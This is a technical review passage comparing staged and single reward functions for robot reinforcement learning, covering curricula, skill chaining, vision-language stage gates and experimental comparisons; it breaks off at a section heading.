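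Part of the drop may come from how performance was measured. Surrendering a bad hand loses only half the bet, so it can be the right choice even though it gives up any chance of winning. But the curriculum also could not return to an earlier stage, and Alasti and colleagues suggest letting it settle on a smaller set of actions. A simpler safeguard is to save the policy after each stage and test every saved policy on the final task.

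### Losing the ability to adapt

A policy can also retain too much of the behaviour it learned in an earlier stage. Training usually makes its actions less random, so by the second stage it may explore very little. If the new reward shares terms with the old one, the old behaviour already earns some reward, and further training may produce only a slight variation on it.

Many robot policies choose each action by adding random noise to a preferred value. Suppose a grasp requires a gripper command at least 0.5 above the preferred value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the policy tries such a command on about 31% of steps, but if training has reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, it tries one about once in 3.5 million steps.

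At the start of each task, Choi et al. therefore reset the policy's noise to its initial level but keep the rest of the policy, so the robots try variations of the behaviour they have learned. They also replace the critic, which estimates future reward, with a new random one, because the old estimates belong to the previous reward function. He et al. instead carried over the critic's first layer. None of CRAFT's comparisons isolates the effect of its resets.

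### When one stage ends where the next can't start

Skill chaining avoids forgetting because each stage has its own policy, so training the grasping policy doesn't change the reaching policy. But each policy works only from the kinds of states it started from in training, and the previous policy may end in a different kind of state. For example, a gripper can reach a cube with its fingers pointing the wrong way to grasp it.

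*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that build behaviour from skills, describes policies as funnels. Each policy leads from a wide range of starting states to a narrow range of end states, and a chain works if each policy's end states fall within the next policy's starting states.

*VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) tested 640 hand-overs between pairs of skills, using a large pretrained robot policy that follows written instructions. When one skill directly followed another, success fell from 98.0% to 14.2%. Returning the arm to its home position in between raised it to 82.8%. Most of the remaining failures were collisions with things the first skill had moved. For instance, an open drawer seriously disrupted five of the nine skills that came after it.

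Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* that solving this problem for the second policy by training it from a wider range of starting states creates the same problem for the third. A policy that starts from more varied states also tends to end in more varied states, so each later policy needs a wider range of starting states than the one before it.

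One method changes the states in which each stage ends. It trains a classifier to recognise states from which the next policy has succeeded, and adds the classifier's score to the reward when the current stage finishes. A robot that attaches a table leg gets more reward if it also leaves the workspace tidy enough for the next leg. In simulated furniture assembly, this method succeeded 56% of the time for a chair and 87% for a table, compared with 0% and 59% for only widening the range of starting states.

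*SkillWeave* (2026) applies the same idea without retraining the next policy. Near the end of a skill, it steers the robot towards states that resemble the starting states in the next skill's training data. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another approach, which trains a short extra policy to take the robot from the end of one skill to the start of the next.

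The completion condition can also cause failures. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move to a can and pick it up. If the first stage ends as soon as the can is visible, the robot may still be too far away to reach it. The paper proposes testing both whether the current skill has finished and whether the next one is ready to start.

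### When one joint reward is better

Training each stage separately is more useful when an agent trained on the whole task rarely gets past the early stages. If the agent reaches the later stages often enough to learn from them, training on the whole task with one joint reward, staged or not, is better, especially when how it completes one stage affects the next.

*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) compared training a separate policy for each stage with training a single policy for the whole task, which was to reach for an object, grasp it and lift it. Each method had 15 training runs. The separate policies needed about 195,000 steps in total, and the single policy needed about 292,000 in the runs that reached the target success rate. Chained together, the separate policies succeeded in 85.8% of attempts, compared with 91.4% for the single policy.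 However, the worst chain succeeded 66.7% of the time, while one single policy never learned the task. Without that run, the single policy's average is about 98%. A team that can repeat a failed run would therefore get a higher success rate by training a single policy.

Some attempts fail at every stage. The chain's overall success rate is the product of the rates for reaching, grasping and lifting, 0.956 × 0.912 × 0.985, or about 86%. With ten stages at 95% each, about 60% of attempts would succeed.

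Joint training can also teach the agent to prepare for the next stage. Suppose a quick grasp takes 10 steps but leaves the cube at an angle, so placing it works half the time. A careful grasp takes 14 steps, and placing then works 95% of the time. Placing takes another 20 steps, and γ is 0.99.

| Reward | Quick grasp | Careful grasp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the grasp | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 | 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.87 |
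| 1 for placing the cube | 0.5 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.37 | 0.95 × 0.99³⁴ ≈ 0.68 |

An agent learns the quick grasp when it trains on grasping alone and the careful grasp when it trains on the whole task. Training on grasping alone leaves out information about the rest of the task, and the classifier used by Lee and colleagues adds some of it to the reward for the earlier stage.

A curriculum also relies on a prediction that training on one task will help with another. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, explain that this is hard to predict because training on a task can affect both immediate performance on other tasks and how well the agent learns later. They had a language model estimate these effects for 256 goals in the game Craftax. The estimates helped most when the aim was to learn one particular goal.

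An agent can also practise late stages without separate rewards or policies. Wong (2026), in *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, kept the task and its reward fixed but started about 30% of the agent's training episodes from states it had already reached, at points just before the sub-task it was struggling with. Because the agent produced these states itself, they match those in a full attempt more closely than starting states chosen by a designer.

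Training each stage separately raised the average success rate of the middle half of the runs from 36.3% to 99.0% on a task where a robot arm lifts a cube. It helped less with opening a cabinet drawer, where the average over all runs barely changed and the worst run's success rate fell from 55.0% to 10.9%. Wong warns that an agent can learn a solution that works only from the saved states, so he measured success only in episodes that began from the normal starting position.

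## How are stages recognised from camera images?

A program that rewards a robot for grasping a cube needs the cube's position and whether the gripper is holding it. A simulator provides both. On a real robot, joint sensors give the position of the gripper and the opening between its fingers, but they don't locate the cube, and fingers that have stopped halfway may have closed on something else. Some completion conditions are hard to write even in a simulator. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a folded cloth, which the simulator stores as a large set of points with no simple rule for what counts as a fold.

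Training in simulation and then moving the policy to a real robot avoids part of the problem if the stage tests are used only during training, as in Mu and colleagues' work. But a policy that takes the current stage as an input, as in PRM4RL and ARM-FM, still needs that input after training. For real robots, Mu and colleagues suggest touch sensors to detect a grasp, and cameras or vision-language models to detect that an object is in place. Cameras are more general, because the same camera can show a grasp, an open drawer and a folded shirt. However, the completion condition then depends on judging an image, and the judgement is sometimes wrong.

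### From simulator tests to labelled video

Mu and colleagues' DrS still relied on the simulator. For the cabinet door, people supplied the stages and the two short tests mentioned earlier, and DrS learned the rest of the reward from data. It trained a classifier for each stage to distinguish attempts that got past the stage from attempts that didn't, and gave the agent more reward in states typical of attempts that got past it. On new objects, these rewards worked about as well as hand-written ones in two of the three groups of tasks.

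The tests didn't have to be precise. When Mu and colleagues loosened the condition for "object is placed" from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm, agents learned about equally fast. This is encouraging for tests based on camera images, although random errors do more harm than a condition that is always a little loose. The number of stages mattered more. Agents learned more slowly with two stages than with three, and a reward learned with only one stage failed to train them.

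*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses video instead of a simulator. Earlier reward models often learned progress from a frame's position in a successful demonstration, so a frame halfway through the video was labelled 0.5. This labelling fails for folding a T-shirt, because flattening the shirt can take a few seconds or most of the video. A flattened shirt might be labelled 0.2 in one video and 0.8 in another.

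In SARM, people define the stages, and annotators mark where each one starts and ends in the video. A program then calculates the average share of time that each stage takes. Suppose picking up a shirt takes 10% of the time on average, flattening it 50% and folding it 40%. A flattened shirt gets the label 0.6, and a shirt halfway through the folding stage gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, however slow the person was. One network learns from these labels to estimate the stage, and a second learns to estimate the progress within it.

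Chen and colleagues tested SARM on 36 attempts by a real robot, of which a third succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. SARM sorted 35 correctly, while ReWiND, a reward model that estimates progress without stages, sorted 27 correctly. Both models train partly on demonstrations that run backwards for a while, so that the training data includes falling as well as rising progress. Without these reversed clips, SARM sorted only 30 correctly and rated failed attempts too highly, presumably because people's demonstrations almost always move forward.

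Chen and colleagues mainly used SARM to choose what a policy should imitate. Their 200 hours of demonstrations varied in quality, so they gave more weight to the parts where SARM's progress estimate rose.

| How the policy used the demonstrations | Folding a flattened shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, equally weighted | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only those under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
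| Weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

With 12 attempts per cell, the difference between SARM and ReWiND is uncertain, but the gain over equal weighting is far too large to be due to chance.

SARM needs new annotations for every new task. *SARM2* (2026) instead sorts video segments into 22 classes based on common action primitives, so that one stage estimator can serve many tasks. Yang and colleagues derive the stages from unsegmented expert videos.

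### VLLR: progress estimates only at the start

A general vision-language model needs no annotated video of the task. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used one in its method, VLLR, to improve a policy that had already learned household tasks by imitation. The robot and houses were simulated, but the policy and the vision-language model both worked from camera images.

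A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives the instruction and a structured list of the rooms and objects in the house, and writes an ordered list of sub-goals. (A real robot would first have to build the list of rooms and objects.) A vision-language model, Amazon's Nova Pro, then receives the sub-goals and the two latest images. It identifies the current sub-goal and estimates the progress of the whole task as a number from 0 to 1. Yong and colleagues chose Nova Pro because a Qwen model tended to report completion too early and CLIP's scores had no clear relation to progress.

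The agent earns a reward only when the estimate exceeds its highest value so far. This prevents it from being rewarded twice for the same progress, but a single false peak can block later rewards. For example, the estimates 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 give rewards of 0.1, 0, 0.8, 0, 0, and the agent then gets nothing for real progress until the estimate passes 0.9. VLLR therefore compares each estimate with the median of its neighbours and sets the estimate to zero if it is too far above that median. In the example, the neighbours of 0.9 have a median of 0.15, so 0.9 is set to zero and the rewards become 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0. Because the filter also uses later images, it can run only after the robot has finished collecting a batch of experience.

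Nova Pro is too slow and expensive to call at every step of a training run of up to 50 million steps. Yong and colleagues call it only during the first 200,000 steps, and use its rewards only to initialise the value function, the network that predicts future reward. After that, the policy trains on the sparse success reward plus a small bonus for self-certainty, which is higher when the policy concentrates its probability on a few actions.

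This choice also limits the harm from recognition errors. A wrong progress estimate distorts the starting values, which later training can correct, but the agent never trains its policy to collect a mistaken reward. The starting values are imperfect even if every estimate is right, because they predict how much new progress remains, which shrinks towards the end of the task while the chance of success grows.

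The table gives success rates with each part of the method added to the sparse reward.

| Task | Sparse reward only | Plus Nova Pro phase | Plus self-certainty | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and pick up an object | 65.2% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| Find an object | 85.0% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Find an object by its use | 79.7% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 90.1% |

Before this training, the policy succeeded at the first task 14% of the time, so the sparse reward accounts for most of the improvement. When self-certainty is already in use, the Nova Pro phase adds 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The phase seems to help more with efficiency. On the first task, a score that also penalises unnecessary steps rose from 54.7% to 63.8% when Yong and colleagues added only this phase.

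### RoboStep: a yes-or-no question for each stage

In RoboStep, the vision-language model only has to determine whether the current stage is complete, which is easier than estimating the progress of the whole task.

Before training, GPT-5.5 writes the stages, a dense reward for each one, and a description of what the completed stage looks like. During training, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the current stage is complete. It receives that stage's description, an image from the start of the attempt and the current image, and outputs "success", "failure" or "unknown". Only "success" moves the task to the next stage. The agent then receives a one-time bonus, and the next stage's reward becomes active. The policy also receives the stage number.

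Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 75 simulated tasks. The policies averaged 49.0% success with RoboStep, compared with 11.8% with the best of five models that estimated overall progress from images. The easier question explains only part of this gap. RoboStep also uses simulator positions to compute its dense rewards and to decide when to consult the gate, whereas the five progress models had to produce the whole reward from images.

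In a closer comparison, rules that read the simulator's state replaced the gate. The average success rate with these rules was 58.8%, so recognising stages from images lowered the rate by about ten percentage points. On cloth, rope and water tasks, however, the gate reached 38.3% and the rules 31.2%, which fits the earlier point about folded cloth.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies in simulated copies of four real scenes and then ran them on a real robot. The gate checked the camera images at regular intervals to update the stage number. The policies succeeded in 25.0% of real attempts on average, compared with 16.7% for policies without the stage number. Both rates are low, but the stage number helped on all four tasks.

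### What one false completion does to the reward

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for completing each stage of Pick Cube, and up to 1 more for progress while reaching for the cube and while moving it to the goal. The goal is 0.1 m above the table, and the cube starts 0.3 m from the goal. The gripper reaches the cube and stops with its fingers open on either side, which looks like a grasp from the camera's angle. The arm then pushes the cube along the table until it is directly under the goal.

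| Event | Reward if the gate is right | Reward if the gate reports a grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper reaches the cube | 2 | 2 |
| Fingers stand open around the cube | 0 | 1 |
| Arm shoves the cube under the goal | 0 | 0.67 |
| Total | 2 | 3.67 |

A robot that really grasps the cube and carries it two-thirds of the way to the goal also gets 2 + 1 + 0.67 = 3.67. If the gate makes this mistake regularly, the agent has little reason to learn to close its fingers. Here the camera angle caused the mistake by chance, but a policy can also learn to cause such mistakes.

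The opposite error, missing a real grasp, does less harm. If the gate detects the grasp ten steps late, the agent still gets its point, discounted to 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues measured this difference by replacing the gate with one that made errors at a chosen rate. On three simulated tasks, policies succeeded 94.0% of the time with a perfect gate. Success fell to 66.0% when the gate missed 30% of completed stages, and to 21.8% when it accepted 30% of incomplete ones.

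Checking more often gives the gate more chances to accept an incomplete stage, which is the worse error. If each check of an incomplete stage has an independent 5% chance of this error, the chance of at least one in 20 checks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This may explain why policies on Meta-World succeeded 31.4% of the time when the gate checked every 128 steps but only 12.7% when it checked every 16.

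### Progress that jumps back

The effect of an error also depends on how the reward uses the estimate. With potential-based shaping, a brief error cancels out in the discounted total. Suppose the potential should stay at 1 but reads 2 for a single step, and γ is 0.99. The agent receives 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 and then 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01. After discounting, these add up to −0.0199, the same as if the potential had stayed at 1. The false peak still adds noise to training.

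VLLR's running maximum treats every fall in progress as noise, even when the robot has dropped the object. RoboStep has a similar problem during an attempt, because its gate normally moves the stage number only forward. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues let the gate compare the current image with an earlier valid one and move the stage number back. When they tested this on trained policies by undoing part of the task, the policies recovered and finished 76.0% of the time, compared with 1.5% when the gate couldn't move the stage number back. The policies could already repeat the lost stage and only needed the right stage number.

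### How often vision-language models misjudge a robot

Real vision-language models can accept more than 30% of incomplete stages. Zhang and colleagues gave five models 200 completed and 200 incomplete moments from each of two tasks, and the models accepted between 38.5% and 89.5% of the incomplete ones. Qwen3.5-9B, the gate in the main experiments, accepted about 80%. The main experiments still worked, probably because the simulator's rule had to hold for several steps before the gate ran, so most incomplete stages never reached it. A robot without a simulator doesn't have this filter.

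These rates did not predict success well. On one task, the model that accepted 89.5% of incomplete moments produced the best of the five policies, with a success rate of 58%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The timing of a gate's errors may also matter more than their number.

Broader evidence points to the same bias. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, had 13 models judge 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model scored 0.77. When the evidence was ambiguous, models tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't help. (CRAFT's image-based judge, which leaned towards "failure", would score 0.79 on its own small test.)

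FailBench covers whole attempts, but its hardest cases resemble checking for a grasp. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where the outcome depended on physical contact. Cropping the images to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's average by only about two percentage points. A touch sensor may still be a better way to check for a grasp.

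A model's score for the same robot behaviour can also change with the wording of the instruction. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and wrote 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. Rewording often changed a model's progress score substantially, and could change its judgement from failure to success. Using a larger model or explicit reasoning did not reliably fix this. Models trained specifically to score robot behaviour were much more stable, although in FailBench the models trained specifically to detect failures were mostly less accurate than general ones.

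A staged reward has a separate description for each stage, and this kind of error can occur in any of them. RoboStep writes the descriptions once and keeps them fixed, which prevents the reward from changing between attempts, but the wording may still be poor. A designer could check this by testing several wordings on the same recordings before training.

### RoboLongR: scenes that only look finished

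Some errors remain even if a model reads the current image perfectly. To store an object in a drawer, a robot has to open the drawer, put the object in and close it. If the robot closes the drawer without putting the object in, the final image looks like success.

In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a reward model with a memory that carries information forward from earlier images, so it can use the history of the attempt. To teach it that order matters, they cut successful demonstrations into segments and swap two of the segments. After a swap, for example, the robot might open the drawer, close it and only then try to place the object. Frames before the swap keep their progress labels, and all later frames are labelled zero.

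These stages come from the data, with boundaries where the model's progress curve bends sharply, and no language model supplies them. The policy uses a second, coarser set of stages from templates such as reach, grasp, lift and place.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on 88 simulated tasks and a collection of real demonstrations, then used it on 18 other simulated tasks. Policies trained only by imitation succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for policies refined with ReWiND's reward and 31.8% for policies refined with RoboLongR. On a real robot, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts and ReWiND in 10.

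Without the swapped segments, RoboLongR's success rate in simulation fell to 24.3%, a larger drop than from removing the memory or any other part tested. In a separate test on 180 pairs of recordings, the model gave the correctly ordered version a higher average score than the reordered one in 90% of pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND. Splicing in a matching segment from another demonstration while keeping the order barely lowered the model's score, so the model was not simply reacting to cuts in the video.

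The swaps can also teach the model to reject valid behaviour. A robot setting a table can often place the fork before or after the plate, but a swapped demonstration still counts as wrong. The advantage over ReWiND was smaller on tasks with a flexible order (25.9% against 21.6%) than on tasks with strict prerequisites (37.8% against 23.6%). The two groups also differ in other ways, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

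RoboLongR can correct its reward model during training if it receives a signal for whether the whole task succeeded. If three attempts in a row fail even though each scored above 0.65 at some point, RoboLongR trains the reward model to give all three a score of zero. This catches repeated false completions without labels for individual stages. But the final failure doesn't show which stage went wrong, so the correction also lowers the score for any stages the robot completed properly.

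## Do staged rewards beat single rewards in experiments?

Papers that propose a staged reward usually report that it beats the alternatives, often by a wide margin. But the staged method normally differs from the alternatives in other ways, such as a newer language model or more training, so a higher success rate doesn't prove that the stages caused the improvement. In the few experiments that change little besides the stages, stages help a great deal when the robot has to do different things at different points in the task, and much less on short or simple tasks.

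### What a fair test holds equal

In an ideal test, two reward functions would contain the same terms and differ only in whether the current stage determines which terms count. A designer would tune each one separately, and agents would train on each from scratch many times, for the same number of steps. None of the experiments below fully meets this standard. How close they come depends mainly on whether both sides used the same language model, information in the prompt, number of training runs and learning algorithm.

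The choice of language model can matter more than any other part of the method. In *MLREF* (2026), which assembles rewards from reusable pieces of code, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o hurt results more than removing any part of the method did. The effect can be smaller when the model only has to divide up the task. *StructRL* (2026) trains large pretrained robot policies on household tasks. With identical training settings, the success rate was 49.1% when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the stages and 45.7% when the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B wrote them.

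The prompt can determine whether the program has stages, as it did for Pick Cube. An instruction in the prompt can rule stages out. For example, *RDA* (2026), the paper on the Reward Design Agent, reruns Eureka with a prompt that requires the final reward to be a weighted sum of its parts.

More training runs give a method more chances to find a good reward. Suppose one in five generated rewards works. Trying nine rewards then gives an 87% chance of finding at least one that works, and trying 20 gives a 99% chance.

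An experiment comparing staged and single rewards should use the same learning algorithm settings and inputs for both. If the policy receives the current stage as an input only in the staged method, the experiment tests the effect of that information as well as the effect of the reward.

Researchers can match most of these conditions. *RDA* reruns Eureka with the same GPT-5 model, training budget and task instructions as its own method, the Reward Design Agent, but the feedback differs. The Reward Design Agent examines the robot's attempts visually and assesses which subtasks it completed, while Eureka uses reward statistics. The comparison is therefore a good test of the feedback, but it doesn't test whether staged rewards help.

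### InterEvolve with and without stages

Xu and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They ran InterEvolve on eight humanoid robot tasks, then repeated the search with one component removed at a time.

| Version of the search | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full search | 86.5% |
| No description of the scene in the prompt | 78.7% |
| New programs each round instead of edits to the best one | 68.9% |
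| One starting position per test instead of several | 68.4% |
| No automatic tuning of the constants | 51.6% |
| Only one stage allowed | 44.7% |

The one-stage search used the same language model, variables, controller and simulation budget as the full search, and the optimiser tuned its constants in the same way. Restricting programs to one stage lowered performance by about 42 percentage points, more than any other change did.

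Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first and last rows of the table, but it may explain the order of the last two rows. The full search's success rate was 75.0% after the first round of revision, then 76.8%, 73.6% and finally 86.5%, so the result of a single search can vary by ten points depending on when it stops.

Limiting programs to one stage probably also made them harder to improve, because InterEvolve normally repairs programs one stage at a time and combines stages from different programs, which it can't do when there is only one. Some of the 42 points may therefore come from stages making a program easier to repair rather than making it a better reward. However, a one-stage program can still read live measurements, such as the distance from the box to its target, so it could imitate a change of stage inside its formula. A strict weighted sum might have done worse than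 44.7%.

Xu and colleagues also tested unrevised programs. After automatic tuning, a program written by people succeeded 18.0% of the time, and DeepSeek's first draft succeeded 34.6% of the time.

| Task | Human program, tuned | DeepSeek's first draft, tuned | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box to a mark | 96.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Carry it at mid height | 0.0% | 40.6% | 100.0% |
| Carry it at chest height | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
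| Tip it onto a new face | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| Push it through a gate | 0.0% | 25.0% | 73.4% |
| Push it around an obstacle | 0.0% | 4.7% | 71.9% |
| Kick it to a mark | 17.2% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Lift it onto a support | 29.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% |

These figures show the value of revising a program rather than staging it. DeepSeek's first draft probably had stages already, because its prompt asks for a staged reward. The one-stage search, which revises its programs, still did better on average, at 44.7% against 34.6%. The search also used more computing, at 2.1 GPU-hours per task against 0.6 for the tuned drafts.

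The search did not improve results on the task of pushing a box to a mark, because the tuned programs already solved it. If the one-stage search also solved that task every time, it averaged about 37% on the other seven tasks, compared with 84.6% for the full search.

All of these results come from a controller that never trains on the reward. They measure how well a program draws out behaviour the controller already has, not how quickly an agent would learn. An agent that trains on a single reward for millions of steps has time to discover that it must touch a box before it can leave it on a table, even if touching it lowers the score for a while. InterEvolve's controller gets no such practice, so a single reward may be a bigger handicap for it than for an agent that learns.

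### Taking the conditions out of expert rewards

Xie and colleagues tested single and staged rewards on agents that learn. They took the expert-written rewards for their six ManiSkill2 tasks, deleted every if-else statement and added up the remaining terms. On Lift Cube, Pick Cube and Turn Faucet, agents did about as well with these single rewards as with the reward programs that GPT-4 wrote without examples. On the three harder tasks, the single rewards failed.

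This test doesn't need a language model to rewrite the reward, so the quality of generated code cannot explain the failure. But deleting the conditions changes several things at once. With a cabinet drawer, for example, the expert's reward for opening speed and the penalty for moving once the drawer is open would both apply at every step, and the bonuses for reaching each stage would disappear.

The expert had chosen the weights for the staged version, and Xie and colleagues had set up the learning algorithm to suit the expert's rewards. They did not describe any retuning for the stripped versions. In InterEvolve, skipping the tuning hurt results almost as much as removing the stages, so a single reward with weights tuned for it might have done better on the harder tasks.

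GPT-4's programs allow a similar but weaker comparison. For Push Chair, GPT-4 wrote a weighted sum without an example. With an example, it wrote a program that gives extra points when the robot is near the chair, when the chair is near its target and when the chair has stopped moving there. On two of the six tasks, which no generated reward fully solved, programs written with an example did markedly better than those written without one. The example also supplied tested formulas and constants, though, so stages may not explain the whole difference.

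A task with several steps doesn't necessarily need a staged reward. Lift Cube and Pick Cube both require the robot to reach, grasp and lift, yet a plain sum of reward terms was good enough. These steps don't conflict, so the robot never has to undo one to make progress on the next.

### CRAFT against Eureka

In CRAFT, the stages are separate training tasks, so its experiments test a curriculum together with the rewards written for it. Choi and colleagues compared CRAFT with five alternatives on their three tasks for pairs of robots: passing through a gate (Gate), climbing a seesaw (Seesaw) and lifting a pot (Lift). The table omits one alternative, the example reward from CRAFT's prompt, which never exceeded 10%.

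| Method | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward supplied with the environment | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| CRAFT's final reward without the curriculum | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| CurricuLLM | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| Eureka | 83% | 15% | 41% |
| CRAFT | 78% | 59% | 95% |

CRAFT did much better than Eureka on Seesaw and Lift and slightly worse on Gate. But Choi and colleagues ran each method five times and averaged only the best three runs. Leaving out the two worst runs hides failures and helps methods with unreliable results the most.

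Other published figures let us calculate or bound the average over all five runs. For example, only three of CRAFT's five Seesaw runs had any success, so the average over all five is 59 × 3/5, or about 36%. Eureka's five Lift policies succeeded 8%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 52% of the time, which averages 29%. Where a range appears below, the missing runs could have scored anything from zero up to the average of the best three.

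| Method, all five runs | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurricuLLM | 17% | 13% | 15% |
| Eureka | 50–83% | 9–15% | 29% |
| CRAFT | 47–63% | 36% | 57–76% |

CRAFT's lead on Seesaw and Lift survives this correction, although the success rates are much less impressive.

The most important negative finding is that, on three tasks, a curriculum without repairs did no better than a search for one good reward. Choi and colleagues gave CurricuLLM the same style of prompt as CRAFT, but CurricuLLM has no repair step. Over all five runs, it did worse than Eureka, which searches for a single reward, on Gate and Lift and about the same on Seesaw.

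The repaired reward was not enough by itself either. Robots trained from scratch on CRAFT's final reward succeeded in only 8% to 25% of attempts, even counting only the best three runs. CRAFT's own robots used the same reward, so their higher success must come from their earlier training. But the repairs had fitted that reward to robots that could already do the earlier tasks, so it may have suited untrained robots poorly. The result shows that this particular reward depends on the curriculum, and a single reward designed for untrained robots could do better.

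The training budgets match only approximately. Choi and colleagues cut Eureka's usual 80 policies per search to nine to match CRAFT, although a CRAFT curriculum can take up to 20 training runs. The number of runs also doesn't reflect differences in practice time, since each Eureka policy starts from scratch while CRAFT's final policy builds on training from every earlier task.

Eureka had an advantage in selecting rewards because it used the true success rate, whereas CRAFT relied on o4-mini, which sometimes rejected successful policies. Both methods had the same helper functions, environment descriptions, example reward and learning algorithm.

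An experiment without a curriculum also supports the Gate result. Choi and colleagues applied CRAFT's repair process directly to the whole task, and the average success rate over all five runs rose from 0% to about 60% after five rounds of repair. That is within the full system's range of 47–63%, so the repairs can explain the full system's whole result on this task.

The policies also differed in ways that success rates don't measure. In Lift, Eureka's robots often twisted around the handles or raised the pot through accidental contact, while CRAFT's successful robots usually lined up with the handles and gripped them before lifting. A policy that lifts the pot by accident in simulation is less likely to work on a real robot.

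*DHRCL* (2026), a paper from outside robotics, separates the effect of the schedule from the effect of the reward more clearly. It trains language models to write code, with separate rewards for valid syntax, running without errors, passing tests and having the right structure. Moving between training stages according to the model's progress worked better than combining the rewards in a fixed way or switching stages at preset times. The stages are phases of training, as in CRAFT. When the paper reversed the order of two phases in the way it assigned credit to parts of the code, results were worse than when it used either phase alone.

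### PRM4RL against other staged methods

The largest gaps come from the PRM4RL experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that PRM4RL had success rates near 100% at picking an object out of a hole and at setting a peg upright, while Text2Reward and ELLM, an earlier method that rewards an agent for following a language model's plan, had success rates below 15%. Each result covers five training runs, and every method used the same learning algorithm and settings.

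Neither rival is clearly a single reward. Many Text2Reward programs contain stages, especially those GPT-4 wrote when given an example, and Zhang and colleagues used those programs whenever they existed. For Lift Cube and Pick Cube, they therefore compared one staged reward with another.

They also rebuilt ELLM as a fully staged method for robot tasks. This version received PRM4RL's stage names and used PRM4RL's function to identify the current stage, but it gave a reward only when the agent completed a stage. The gap between this version and PRM4RL therefore shows the value of rewarding progress within stages. The component test by Yang and colleagues supports this. When opening a window and pressing a button, agents rewarded only for moving to the next stage learned late, and their results varied greatly between runs.

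For seven of the 15 tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared their method, which used GPT-4o, with rewards that GPT-4 had written for the original Text2Reward experiments. They generated new Text2Reward programs for the other eight tasks, including the two hard ones, and they state that they used GPT-4o throughout their own experiments. The older model is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

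The prompts were less evenly matched, since PRM4RL's gives far more detailed instructions about stages than Text2Reward's. The comparison also left out Text2Reward's human feedback, so a single poor draft of a reward function could account for a very low success rate on a hard task.

PRM4RL also gives the policy the name of the current stage, but most of the method's advantage came from its reward. When Zhang and colleagues added stage names to the expert's reward, agents did about as well as with the expert's reward alone, and sometimes slightly worse. Agents trained on PRM4RL's reward without stage names learned more slowly than with the full method, but still did better than agents trained on Text2Reward's rewards.

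PRM4RL's success could come from its stages, its potential-based formula or a better prompt. How much the stages contribute is still unclear because none of the variants replaced the staged progress function with a single measure of progress for the whole task while keeping the rest of the formula.

### Comparisons with a sparse reward

Other experiments compare intermediate rewards with a sparse reward, given only for success, which is easier to beat. In a pick-and-place study from October 2026, He and colleagues found that their shaped reward sped up learning. With an obstacle in the way, agents trained on it reached a success rate of about 0.7 after 0.55 to 0.60 million steps, compared with about 1 million for the sparse reward.

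In this comparison, only the agents trained on the sparse reward also used hindsight replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the object ended up. The speed-up from the shaped reward is more convincing because it occurred despite this advantage. However, He and colleagues did not compare their weighted sum with another dense reward, so the speed-up measures the effect of intermediate rewards in general.

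The shaped reward did not raise the final success rate, and carrying over part of a network from a simpler task didn't add to the speed-up. Without the obstacle, agents that started with the transferred layer needed 0.25 to 0.30 million steps to reach a success rate of 0.9, while agents that started without the layer needed about 0.2 million. With only three training runs per setting, small differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that more decomposition is always better.

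How a staged reward handles lost progress can matter as much as having stages. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) tests rewards based on behaviour trees, programs that keep checking which parts of a task still need doing. Agents rewarded only for finishing the whole task almost never succeeded. On one pick-and-place task, agents that could collect each subtask's reward only once also had a success rate near zero. When the reward responded to each subtask's current state, success rose above 60% over four training runs per method.

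The one-time staged reward likely failed because an agent that drops an object after collecting the reward gets nothing for picking it up again. Another version of the staged reward succeeded on the same task, so testing only the one-time version might have led to the conclusion that stages don't help.

### Which tasks gain from stages

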